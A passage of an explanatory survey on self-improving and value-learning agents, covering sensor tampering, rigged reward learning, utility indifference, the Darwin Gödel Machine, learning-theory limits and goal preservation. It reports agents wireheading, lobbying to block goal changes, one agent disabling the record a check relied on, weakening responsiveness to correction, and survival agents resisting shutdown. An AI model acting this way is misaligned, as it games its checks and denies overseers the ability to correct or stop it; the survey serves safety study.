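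In their model, the agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A principal, the person or program judging the result, has the true utility function and issues a reward equal to the utility of s. The agent sees this reward only through its sensors, which its action may have altered. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will see reward r in state s, taking any altered sensors into account.
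- C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) for all the candidates that give s a utility of r yields C(r | s), the probability that the principal would really issue r.

After seeing reward r in state s, the agent keeps only the candidate utility functions that give s a utility of r, so its expected utility is exactly r. Everitt and Hutter conclude that, without further restriction, such an agent wireheads just as readily as one that simply maximises reward.

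They illustrate this with a chess program that can reach a neutral position or lose. Candidate u₁ scores a loss as −1, and candidate u₂ scores it as +1. Both score the neutral position as 0. The program correctly considers u₁ more likely, with a probability of 2/3. Suppose it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show a reward of 1. Only u₂ fits a reward of 1 for losing, so the program becomes certain that u₂ is correct and scores the loss as 1.

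Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In the lost position, C gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3, but with the fixed sensor B gives it a probability of 1. The condition therefore forbids the action. For permitted actions, they prove that the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

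where the sum covers all states and candidates. The observed reward has dropped out. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position, worth 0.

The designers don't have to predict how the agent might tamper with its sensors or find a "sensor altered" variable inside a neural network, because the agent only compares two of its own probabilities. But those probabilities must agree whenever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter show how to work out C from B, using a few states in which the designers know the sensors are accurate. In a toy model with 20 states and 10 candidate utility functions, two such states were enough. A reward-maximising agent always chose the delusion that showed the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only actions that kept the sensors accurate.

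The proof covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works if B and C agree only approximately. The test also allows some tampering. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would leave the probability of each reward at 1/2. (Everitt and Hutter also list the swap as permitted for a loss in their example, apparently by mistake, since a reward of 1 would then have a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3.) The agent gains nothing from the swap if it acts only once, but a later decision based on the swapped reward would serve the wrong goal.

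### Steering what the agent learns

Under Everitt and Hutter's condition, the agent's current probability for each goal must equal the probability it expects, on average, to have after seeing the reward. The car program meets this condition. It expects a 62% chance that its probability for φ₁ will become 0.90 and a 38% chance that it will become 0.37, which averages to its current 0.70. Armstrong calls the condition "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that violates it may avoid evidence. Suppose the cake-or-death agent already knows that the answer would be "cake", but its rule changes its probabilities only if it asks. Asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay the same, and it kills three people.

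*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. The goal of becoming a banker yields a reward of 10, and that of becoming a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her carried a penalty of 1 under both goals, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

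They define two conditions that a learning process should meet:

- It is unriggable if the agent's choice of actions makes no difference to the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by the probability of ending up with each.
- It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. If the child knows that its parents agree but not which career they favour, the process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If the parents' answers are independent and each is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, because the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But the process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of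 parent determines its career.

An agent can exploit this gap. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Reversing the rule leaves white and black equally likely to be the side whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. The program still reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

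Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This is only limited reassurance, because the equivalent process may produce strange goals. In the version with independent parents, if both would say "banker", the equivalent goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

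They also tested these agents on a small grid, using Q-learning. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is closer than the mother, but the mother's answer counts as correct. An agent that asks neither parent gives each goal a probability of 1/2. The "counterfactual" agent in the table pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

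| What the agent knows about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Score under the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

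In the first case, the ordinary agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward function in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by doing so, but it needs a way to estimate what would have happened in its absence.

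For the car program, a process is uninfluenceable only if its linking rule accounts for where the evidence comes from. If the program surveys drivers at a race track, it should expect them to ask for speed regardless of what most buyers want, so their answers should hardly change its probabilities. If it instead adopted the answers as its requirement, it could choose the requirement by choosing whom to survey.

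Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They may even have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely.

### When the goal itself changes

So far the goal has been fixed, but buyers' tastes can change. Suppose the car program sells ten frugal cars in a row for 10 each. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of φ₁ by 4, so they rise from 7:3 to about 2,400,000:1. If buyers then start to prefer speed, the program will need eleven failures in a row before it switches to the fast car, because it still treats the old sales as evidence of what buyers want.

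The designers can fix this by making the goal "whatever buyers want at the time of the sale" and allowing for the chance that tastes change each year. The goal is then constant again, and only the facts vary. But the program now has a reason to change buyers' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard proposes a utility function for a similar problem. It evaluates outcomes at one time by the values people have at another, so an agent could judge a future market by what people want today. This agent would have less reason to manipulate buyers, but it would also give less weight to their genuine changes of mind.

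A goal can also become more precise without being replaced. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both want a rare orange and think that any share one of them gets is the other's loss. On reflection, the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Suppose the baker originally valued "divide the orange" at 5, and now values getting the rind at 8 and getting the rest at 2. The average is still 5, but the baker can now aim for the rind.

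London and Mohseni assume that the value an agent now gives an option equals the value it expects to give that option after reflection. Under this assumption, they prove that refining a currently best option has positive expected value, as long as the agent is uncertain what it will find. They don't subtract anything for the time spent thinking. The result applies when an agent specifies its existing values more exactly, not when an experience or a programmer replaces them.

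Replacing the utility function is harder to handle, because the change may be desirable under one function, old or new, but not the other. Skalse and Shovelain point out in *updating utility functions* that an agent that scores the future by its present function will resist the change, while an agent that scores the future by whichever function it will have then will look for a function that is easy to satisfy.

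Armstrong proposes making the agent indifferent to changes in its utility function. When the function changes from u to v, the agent receives a one-off adjustment equal to what it expected to achieve under u minus what it expects to achieve under v, so it expects the same total whether or not the change happens. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues u fully before the change and v fully afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or blocking the change.

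*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) builds this adjustment into a fixed "container" reward function, which refers to a "payload" reward function that people can replace through an input terminal. Holtman tests it on a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps and can make 10 cars per step. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After the sixth step, people change the value of a petrol car to −2, unless the factory has lobbied them to wait. In each step it spends lobbying, the factory makes 9 petrol cars instead of 10.

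The factory can earn 20 per step before the change but only 10 afterwards. Lobbying for a step costs 2, while each step of delay gains 10, so an agent without the adjustment lobbies as soon as it has enough influence for the gain to exceed the cost. With enough influence, it prevents the change. If the change comes on schedule, 19 steps remain, and without discounting the adjustment is 19 × 20 − 19 × 10 = 190. With the adjustment, the agent did not lobby at any level of influence that Holtman tested.

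An indifferent agent doesn't try to prevent the change, but it has no reason to protect the terminal either, so it might take the terminal apart for spare parts or build other agents that have no terminal. Armstrong adds that it would sacrifice anything it might value after the change for a tiny gain beforehand. The agent also won't stop people from making a bad change, such as going back to petrol cars, which Holtman intends because the aim is to keep people in control.

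Goldstein, in a draft based on work by Pettigrew, suggests that an agent should maximise expected satisfaction across its present and future utility functions, which gives it a reason to accept changes to them. Skalse and Shovelain return to a fixed but unknown goal. They imagine a process that produces a series of ever better utility functions, for example by having simulated human brains study human preferences for many years and pass their notes to successors. If the series has a mathematical limit, the agent's goal is to maximise that limit. The agent can estimate the limit without running the process, and it has a reason to resist anything that would give it a different goal.

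The designers would have to be confident that the series has a limit and that the limit is what they want. The process would also need to contain all the relevant information from the start. Skalse and Shovelain considered letting the process request new facts, such as the results of a survey, but the agent could then influence the survey and, through it, its own goal.

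## Accepting self-changes by test instead of proof

The last of the car program's five options is a test score. The program changes its own code, tries the new version and judges the change by the results. It doesn't have to prove that a rewrite will raise its utility, which a Gödel machine may be unable to do even for a good rewrite. But the results cover only what the program has tried so far. Schmidhuber used this approach himself before designing the Gödel machine.

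### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner with a single life. The learner's policy sets the probabilities of its actions, and some of those actions change the policy itself. Before each change, the learner saves the old values so that it can restore them.

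From time to time, the learner runs the success-story algorithm. This works out the average reward per time step since the latest change and compares it with the average since the change before that. If the first average isn't higher, the algorithm undoes the latest change and repeats the comparison for the previous one. It compares the earliest change with the average over the learner's whole life. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times of the surviving changes, and R(t) the total reward up to the present time t. When the algorithm stops,

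R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

Suppose a learner earns 0.1 per step for 400 steps and then makes change A. It earns 0.2 per step for the next 300 steps and then makes change B. At step 1,000 it runs the algorithm.

| Average reward since B | Average since A | Average over whole life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Keeps both changes |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | Undoes B, keeps A |
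| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Undoes both changes |

In the last row the learner loses A, although A had doubled its reward before B reduced it. The algorithm evaluates each change by everything that follows, including later changes that it may have made possible. Schmidhuber's later utility function u also includes the effects of future rewrites, but it predicts them instead of measuring them as the success-story algorithm does.

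The utility function here is average reward over the rest of the learner's life. The reward comes from the environment and the rule for undoing changes is fixed, but the policy may control when the algorithm runs. This lets the learner wait for delayed rewards, but it could also protect a bad change, since the change won't be undone if the policy never runs the algorithm.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on an agent in a 23-by-23-field maze. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the fields to its left and right were free. It had to find four goals, then five, six and seven, with ten rounds for each set. Its learning method searched through short programs and, after each success, raised the probabilities of the instructions that had worked. When the agent carried its learning over from one set of goals to the next, it needed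 1.82 million steps in total without the algorithm and 873,000 with it. At the end, the learner with the algorithm had 63 changes still in force, while the learner without it, which never undid a change, had 996.

One episode shows where the savings came from. After the agent found the fifth goal, its policy strongly favoured the simplest program for reaching it, which was hard to adapt to the sixth. When too little new reward followed, the algorithm undid some of the policy changes behind this preference, and the agent found the sixth goal sooner.

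The algorithm has only one history, so it can count a lucky gain as an improvement. If the car program rewrote its design procedure just before a tax cut raised all car sales, the algorithm would attribute the rise to the rewrite. The method also assumes that changes that have worked so far will keep working. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) argues that most conceivable universes are too irregular for anything to be learned from the past, and that ours is one of the few regular ones. This is a reason to expect some learning to work, but not any particular change. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber accepts that the older algorithm is much weaker in theory, since it doesn't necessarily favour provably optimal changes.

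### Experience-based AI

Nearly twenty years later, Schmidhuber and two colleagues argued against relying on proof in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016). They worry that a system that proves its rewrites correct by its initial utility function might optimise itself perfectly for the wrong function. A project summary reproduced in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (Kumar, 2016) adds that proofs depend on idealised descriptions of the world, and that finding a substantial rewrite that is provably good takes either great foresight or an intractable search. The summary also mentions Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for a proof-based system to trust its successors.

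Their alternative, experience-based AI, starts from a small "seed" program and grows by making many small changes without reasoning about them first. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, requires each change to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. For example, a program that designs cars might add the rule "a lower roof saves fuel". This is one small rule, and it doesn't replace any existing ones. The program gives it little influence at first, then more as its predictions come true, and removes it if they fail. Steunebrink calls the resulting record a backward-looking "proof" of improvement.

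These properties limit the damage from a bad change but don't eliminate it. Deleting a rule doesn't undo the effects of having followed it, such as a thousand cars that nobody can sit in. Some improvements also require several changes at once, and each change may look useless when rated alone.

In experience-based AI, the system has goals and constraints rather than a single utility formula. Steunebrink keeps these separate from its knowledge, so that learning about cars doesn't change what the system is trying to do. The system also has built-in drives that it can't delete. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber concede that careful programming won't stop it from getting round a drive in other ways, such as modifying its own hardware. They therefore want teachers to develop the system's understanding of its constraints and test that understanding under pressure. For the car program, the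 test might be an urgent order for a 3-litre car when the easiest way to save fuel is to leave out the crash protection.

Steunebrink says this teaching has to make the system's values stable before the system is powerful enough to prevent people from switching it off. But the designers may choose the wrong drive and make it impossible for the system to delete, just as they may choose the wrong fixed utility function. Teaching could correct some of these mistakes if the teachers notice them in time. The 2016 paper cites an existing system called AERA as a proof of concept. The methods for teaching and testing ethical constraints were still under development, so there was little evidence for the proposal's main safety claim.

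### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, use tests to judge self-changes in agents built on language models, for which they consider proof impractical. For example, whether a coding agent benefits from an extra tool for running tests depends on how its underlying model was trained, and a tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another.

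Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes. The system then repeats the following steps, producing one new agent each time:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's records of its past test attempts go through an analysis that produces a proposal for one new feature.
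3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 or so, and the best agents attempt 200 on one of the two benchmarks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. A Gödel machine would never knowingly make such a rewrite unless it could prove a later gain. Here the later gain is a matter of chance, and keeping the lower-scoring agent in the archive makes it possible. The best agent's lineage in the main experiment included two drops in score.

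Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tasks require changes to existing Python projects, and Polyglot tasks are programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original. The agents had learned to view files by line numbers, replace single strings instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one.

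Comparisons with two limited versions of the system help explain the gains, since the full system did better than both on each benchmark. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the coding agents never improved the agent doing the modifying, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system was slow, however, and a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

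The benchmark score serves as the utility function. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also use it to estimate how well an agent will improve itself, because modifying an agent is a coding task. The agents can rewrite their tools and working methods, but not the procedure that maintains the archive and picks parents.

Later systems have changed both the score and the part that agents may rewrite. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on clades, where a clade is an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks and its offspring about 30%, while another solves 35% and its offspring about 50%. A search guided by clades would favour the second agent, even though its own score is lower. The clade measure is closer than an agent's own score to Schmidhuber's utility function, which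 values a rewrite partly for the rewrites it leads to. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two further systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. This gives the agent more of the Gödel machine's freedom, but its designers can still control the goal and decide what counts as an improvement.

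### Tests as requirements

In Hein and Condat's terms, the agent's code is the concept, and the benchmark's tests are requirements. The score gives partial credit for the share of requirements that the concept meets. Running the tests is verification, and validation means finding out whether they were the right tests. Written scoring criteria replace the tests when no program can check the result, as when a second model grades a report against a list of points.

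The Darwin Gödel Machine has two layers of such criteria, an inner check and a benchmark score. The inner check was one of the features it discovered, in which another model evaluates several solutions to a task and selects the best. The agents wrote this check and could rewrite it, but only the benchmark score determined whether an agent with a particular check would have many descendants. A lenient check would select bad solutions and lower the score. This is roughly what Hein and Condat wanted, a requirement inside the machine that the machine revises when the results are poor. The benchmark score has the role they gave to buyers.

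The system does not revise the outer tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future version could change its tasks along with its agents, so that it would no longer have a single fixed objective. This change would also bring back the problem of a machine that chooses convenient requirements.

An agent may learn to pass a fixed test without doing what the designers wanted. Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw this in a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent scored highly by disabling the record that the check relied on. They found no harmful behaviour in their main experiments, but they warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-modification could magnify the omission over many generations.

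Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether their agents' skills transferred between benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent developed on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The best Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original agent and 50.0% for the one developed on SWE-bench. The researchers take both results as evidence of general skill, but the second suggests that much of what an agent learns can be specific to its test. This is perhaps because a Polyglot task usually involves writing one file, whereas a SWE-bench task may involve editing several.

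### The statistical limits of self-improvement

Even with the right tests, a good score can be partly luck. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. An agent that really solves 30.7% of such tasks would solve 38% or more of a random 50 about one time in six. Picking the best of many candidates makes a lucky score like this more likely.

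Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a version of this problem that gets worse as the agent modifies itself, in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. Suppose the car program has to predict from a car's price whether a buyer will take it, and has ten past results at ten different prices. It predicts a sale whenever some polynomial in the price is positive. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can express rules such as "people buy below this price". One of degree 9 can change sign nine times, so it can match any pattern of ten results.

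If the program may raise the degree whenever this improves its record on the ten results, it will eventually match all ten. It could do this even if every buyer had decided by tossing a coin, and it would then predict only half of its future buyers correctly. Each change would look like an improvement, but the program would be losing its ability to learn from its data.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of cases for which a family of rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The VC dimension is 2 for the degree-1 rules and 10 for the degree-9 rules.

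Wang and colleagues ask when a self-modifying learner keeps a standard guarantee from learning theory. The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever process generates the examples. They prove that the learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the family of all rules it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. For the car program, a permanent cap on the degree would preserve the guarantee. Without a cap, no number of examples is enough for every possible market.

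The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the reachable rules together. If each version of a program contained only one rule, each version would have a VC dimension of 0. But if the program could turn into a version containing any rule, the VC dimension of all the reachable rules together would be unlimited. Capping the size of each change wouldn't help either, because small changes add up.

As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it meets two conditions. The new rules must belong to a capped family that the designers fixed in advance, and the error on a separate set of validation examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which any measured error in the family is likely to be wrong, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. If ε is 0.03, τ is 0.01 and the present measured error is 0.30, a new version needs a measured error of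 0.23 or less. As long as both measurements are within ε of the true errors, the new version's true error is at most 0.26 and the old version's is at least 0.27. Each accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least 0.01, so a learner whose true error starts at 0.30 and can fall no lower than 0.10 can accept at most 20 changes.

These gates need a lot of data. Wang and colleagues give ε as roughly √[(K + log(1/δ))/n], up to an unspecified constant, where K is the cap on the VC dimension, n is the number of validation examples and δ is the acceptable probability of error. If the constant is 1, K is 10 and δ is 0.05, an ε of 0.03 takes about 14,000 examples. With 200 examples, the most that the Darwin Gödel Machine used to score an agent during its search, ε is about 0.25. An agent would then have to improve by more than 50 percentage points to pass, whereas the whole SWE-bench run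 improved the score by 30 points.

The 30-point gain can still be real. The formula allows for the worst possible source of examples, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such bounds predict. Fresh tests are also good evidence. The SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot can't come from selecting lucky Polyglot scores, because those scores weren't used to select it. The theorem rules out only a general guarantee for a learner that can expand without limit. It also assumes that all examples come from one unchanging source, whereas a car market changes over time.

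Proof alone wouldn't avoid the problem. In Wang and colleagues' model, the learner makes a change only after proving that it raises immediate utility on the evidence so far, and such a proof can be valid for the degree-9 polynomial. Schmidhuber's target theorem is more demanding because it compares expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. A Gödel machine would take the polynomial's future bad predictions into account if its axioms were accurate and included enough about the market to prove anything about those predictions.

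The two gates protect learning only as long as they stay in place. A learner that can rewrite its own approval rule may have a reason to loosen the gates, since they block changes that would raise its immediate utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring any new rule to keep the same cap. They don't claim to have solved the problem of securing whatever protects the rule. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention a similar idea, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. Both proposals resemble the drives that an experience-based system can't delete, because the program may rewrite nearly everything except the part that keeps it to its purpose.

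Self-modification can also make a program harder to correct, and ordinary test scores may not reveal this. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe a learner that responds to both task reward and human correction. If it gradually gives less weight to correction, it can keep improving at its task while the same amount of correction changes it less and less. In their small simulation, visible performance could stay nearly the same as this happened. They propose testing for the problem by giving the learner a batch of corrections and measuring how far its behaviour shifts. The makers of the car program could do this after each rewrite by adding a new requirement, such as more luggage space, and checking whether the next designs meet it.

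## Would an agent change its own utility function?

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper about tendencies that advanced AI systems would share whatever their goals, contains the best-known argument that an agent wouldn't replace its own goal. An agent chooses actions by how its current utility function scores the results. Replacing that function is also an action, and its main result is a successor that works towards something else. That result will normally score low under the current function, so the agent won't make the change.

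*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that values only chess. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess.

### Omohundro's argument and its exceptions

The argument applies only if the agent has a utility function to protect. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that a self-improving agent would end up with one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. An agent that studied its own code would look for such flaws and remove them until its preferences were consistent enough for a utility function to represent. It would also write the function explicitly, so that later versions of itself would know what to preserve.

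This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. An agent with circular preferences can't use them to decide which preference to drop. It may well end up with some consistent goal, but its starting preferences don't determine which.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. One is a utility function that refers to itself. For example, an agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function equals zero should overwrite that function with zero. Another is a function that takes up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use.

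Omohundro finds deterrence the most interesting exception, and credits it to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival can copy the car program's designs, which would reduce the program's utility by 4 units. Retaliating would reduce it by 1 more, so the program would never retaliate under its present function, and the rival knows this. If the program visibly rewrites its function to value revenge, the rival may leave the program alone, which would save it 4 units as measured by the old function.

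An agent may also accept a partial change of goal to avoid something worse. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its goals, and defeated military systems that would rather have their goals altered than be destroyed. In these cases the agent still uses its old utility function to decide whether to accept the change.

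Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by making an agent averse to it. The agent could build a second agent to run the improved code, or add a new layer of software and modify only that.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, each action also selects the policy or utility function for the next step. The agents differ in how they calculate the value of this choice.

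- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, and it predicts what its modified successor will actually do.

In an invented example, the car program has ten weeks left, and its utility function scores each week's design from 0 to 1. Its designs normally score 0.6. This week it has three options. It can carry on as usual. It can design a car as usual and also install a new utility function that gives every week a score of 1, after which it will have no reason to design anything and will stop. Or it can run an oversized simulation that raises this week's score to 0.9 but overwrites its design software, so that it never designs another car.

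| | Carry on | Install the easy function | Run the oversized simulation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0.9 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.3 | Easy function |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0.9 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.3 | Simulation |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.9 + 9 × 0 = 0.9 | Carry on |

Only the realistic program's estimates match the utility that would result, as measured by the original utility function. The hedonistic program deliberately gives up nearly all of its original utility, while the ignorant program loses nearly all of it by accident.

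The example ties the simulation to the damage, as a physical accident might. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can combine any outward action with any modification, so an ignorant agent has no reason to prefer damaging itself. But it also sees no difference between its current policy and a terrible one, so it may replace one with the other.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with a chess program that enters its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it enter a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. The program then only needs to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case it becomes a "survival agent", which cares only about continuing to exist and could be hard to stop. It might also become indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues warn that building an agent to maximise the utility it receives at each step,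 as in reinforcement learning, gives it an incentive to change its utility function in this way.

### When the goal is safe

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, each policy it later adopts through self-modification will do as well by the original utility function as the first policy would have done in the same situation.

The proof is by contradiction. If the agent chose a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some percept, its expected utility would be lower than if it had kept the original policy, because each percept has a positive probability. This contradicts the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. The same reasoning applies to the successor's choice of its own successor, and so on.

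The theorem permits harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the program faster without changing what it does. A utility function that penalized all self-modification would block useful changes along with harmful ones. The theorem covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its policies, so a successor may contain absurd instructions for a situation that will never arise.

Everitt and colleagues call part of this result nearly tautological. A realistic agent maximises expected utility by its original function, taking its successors' behaviour into account, so it scores well by that function. The useful finding is that the agent must both foresee the effects of a rewrite and score them with its original function. If it scores them with the new function, it will still give itself a goal that is easy to satisfy. An agent that uses the original function but doesn't foresee the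 effects may still damage itself.

An agent with a stable goal might still use a delusion box. The realistic chess program wouldn't set its utility to 1, but it might alter the chessboard software to report wins.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard had proved an earlier version of the result as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*. In Hibbard's notation, a policy π responds to a history h by picking an action a′ and a successor policy π′. Its value is

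v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

Here ha′ is the history with the new action added, and v(π′, ha′) is the average value of π′ over the observations that might follow. The agent's policy π* always picks the action and successor with the highest value. If several choices tie and one of them keeps π*, the agent keeps π*.

Proposition 4 states that π* always chooses itself as its successor. Hibbard assumes that the discount factor γ is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

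1. Suppose that after some history h, π* picks an action a′ and a different successor π′. Since π* keeps itself in a tie, this choice must be strictly better than taking the same action and keeping π*. So v(π′, ha′) > v(π*, ha′).
2. Both sides are averages over the next observation, with the same probabilities. The left side can be larger only if π′ has a higher value than π* after at least one observation o. If h′ is the history ha′o, then v(π′, h′) > v(π*, h′).
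3. Both of these values consist of u(h′) plus γ times the value of what the policy picks next. Removing u(h′) and γ from each side shows that π′ makes a better choice after h′ than π* does.
4. But π* picks the best available action and successor after every history, so no policy can make a better choice. This is a contradiction.

The steps are valid. The ban on reading the program matters in the second step, because if the environment could respond to the agent's code, the probabilities on the two sides might differ. Hibbard also assumes that π* exists. This isn't obvious, because its definition refers to itself and requires a best choice from a possibly infinite set. Everitt and colleagues prove that optimal policies exist in their own model.

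Hibbard's proposition depends mostly on a premise he doesn't list among his assumptions, that the agent uses the same utility function, u, to value every policy, including one that pursues a different goal. The proposition therefore shows that an agent keeps its utility function if it always judges by that function. Hibbard notes the agreement with Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which follows the same rule.

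Hibbard's result guarantees only that at least one of the best policies does not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of an ignorant agent, which could break ties in favour of no change. Their theorem removes the rule about ties and covers every best policy of a realistic agent.

Proposition 4 seems to imply that an agent would never improve its beliefs either. Suppose the car program's model of the market gives a design a 0.8 probability of selling, and a rival model gives 0.3. The program's present model would predict that adopting the rival leads to worse decisions. Hibbard replies that an agent should learn its beliefs by finding the model that best explains its history, rather than choose them by looking forward in this way. The forward-looking test should apply only to changes to the utility function and the discount factor.

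### When others can read or change the code

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's program is part of the environment, which can read, alter or delete it. Each action includes the code that the agent proposes to run next, but the environment determines which code actually runs.

A survival agent has a utility of 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. This agent may stop exploring. Suppose that whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent finds this sufficiently probable, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful.

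Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent can behave in the same way, but their argument relies on a simplified case. The environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and receives a reward of 0. The original agent can use the delusion box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step, so it loses reward only when the simpleton replaces it. Maximising reward is therefore the same task as preserving its code.

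The goal-seeking agent can't watch for threats while it uses the box, so it might seek safety first. Ring and Orseau suggest it could do this by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They expect the knowledge-seeking agent to keep exploring, though more timidly.

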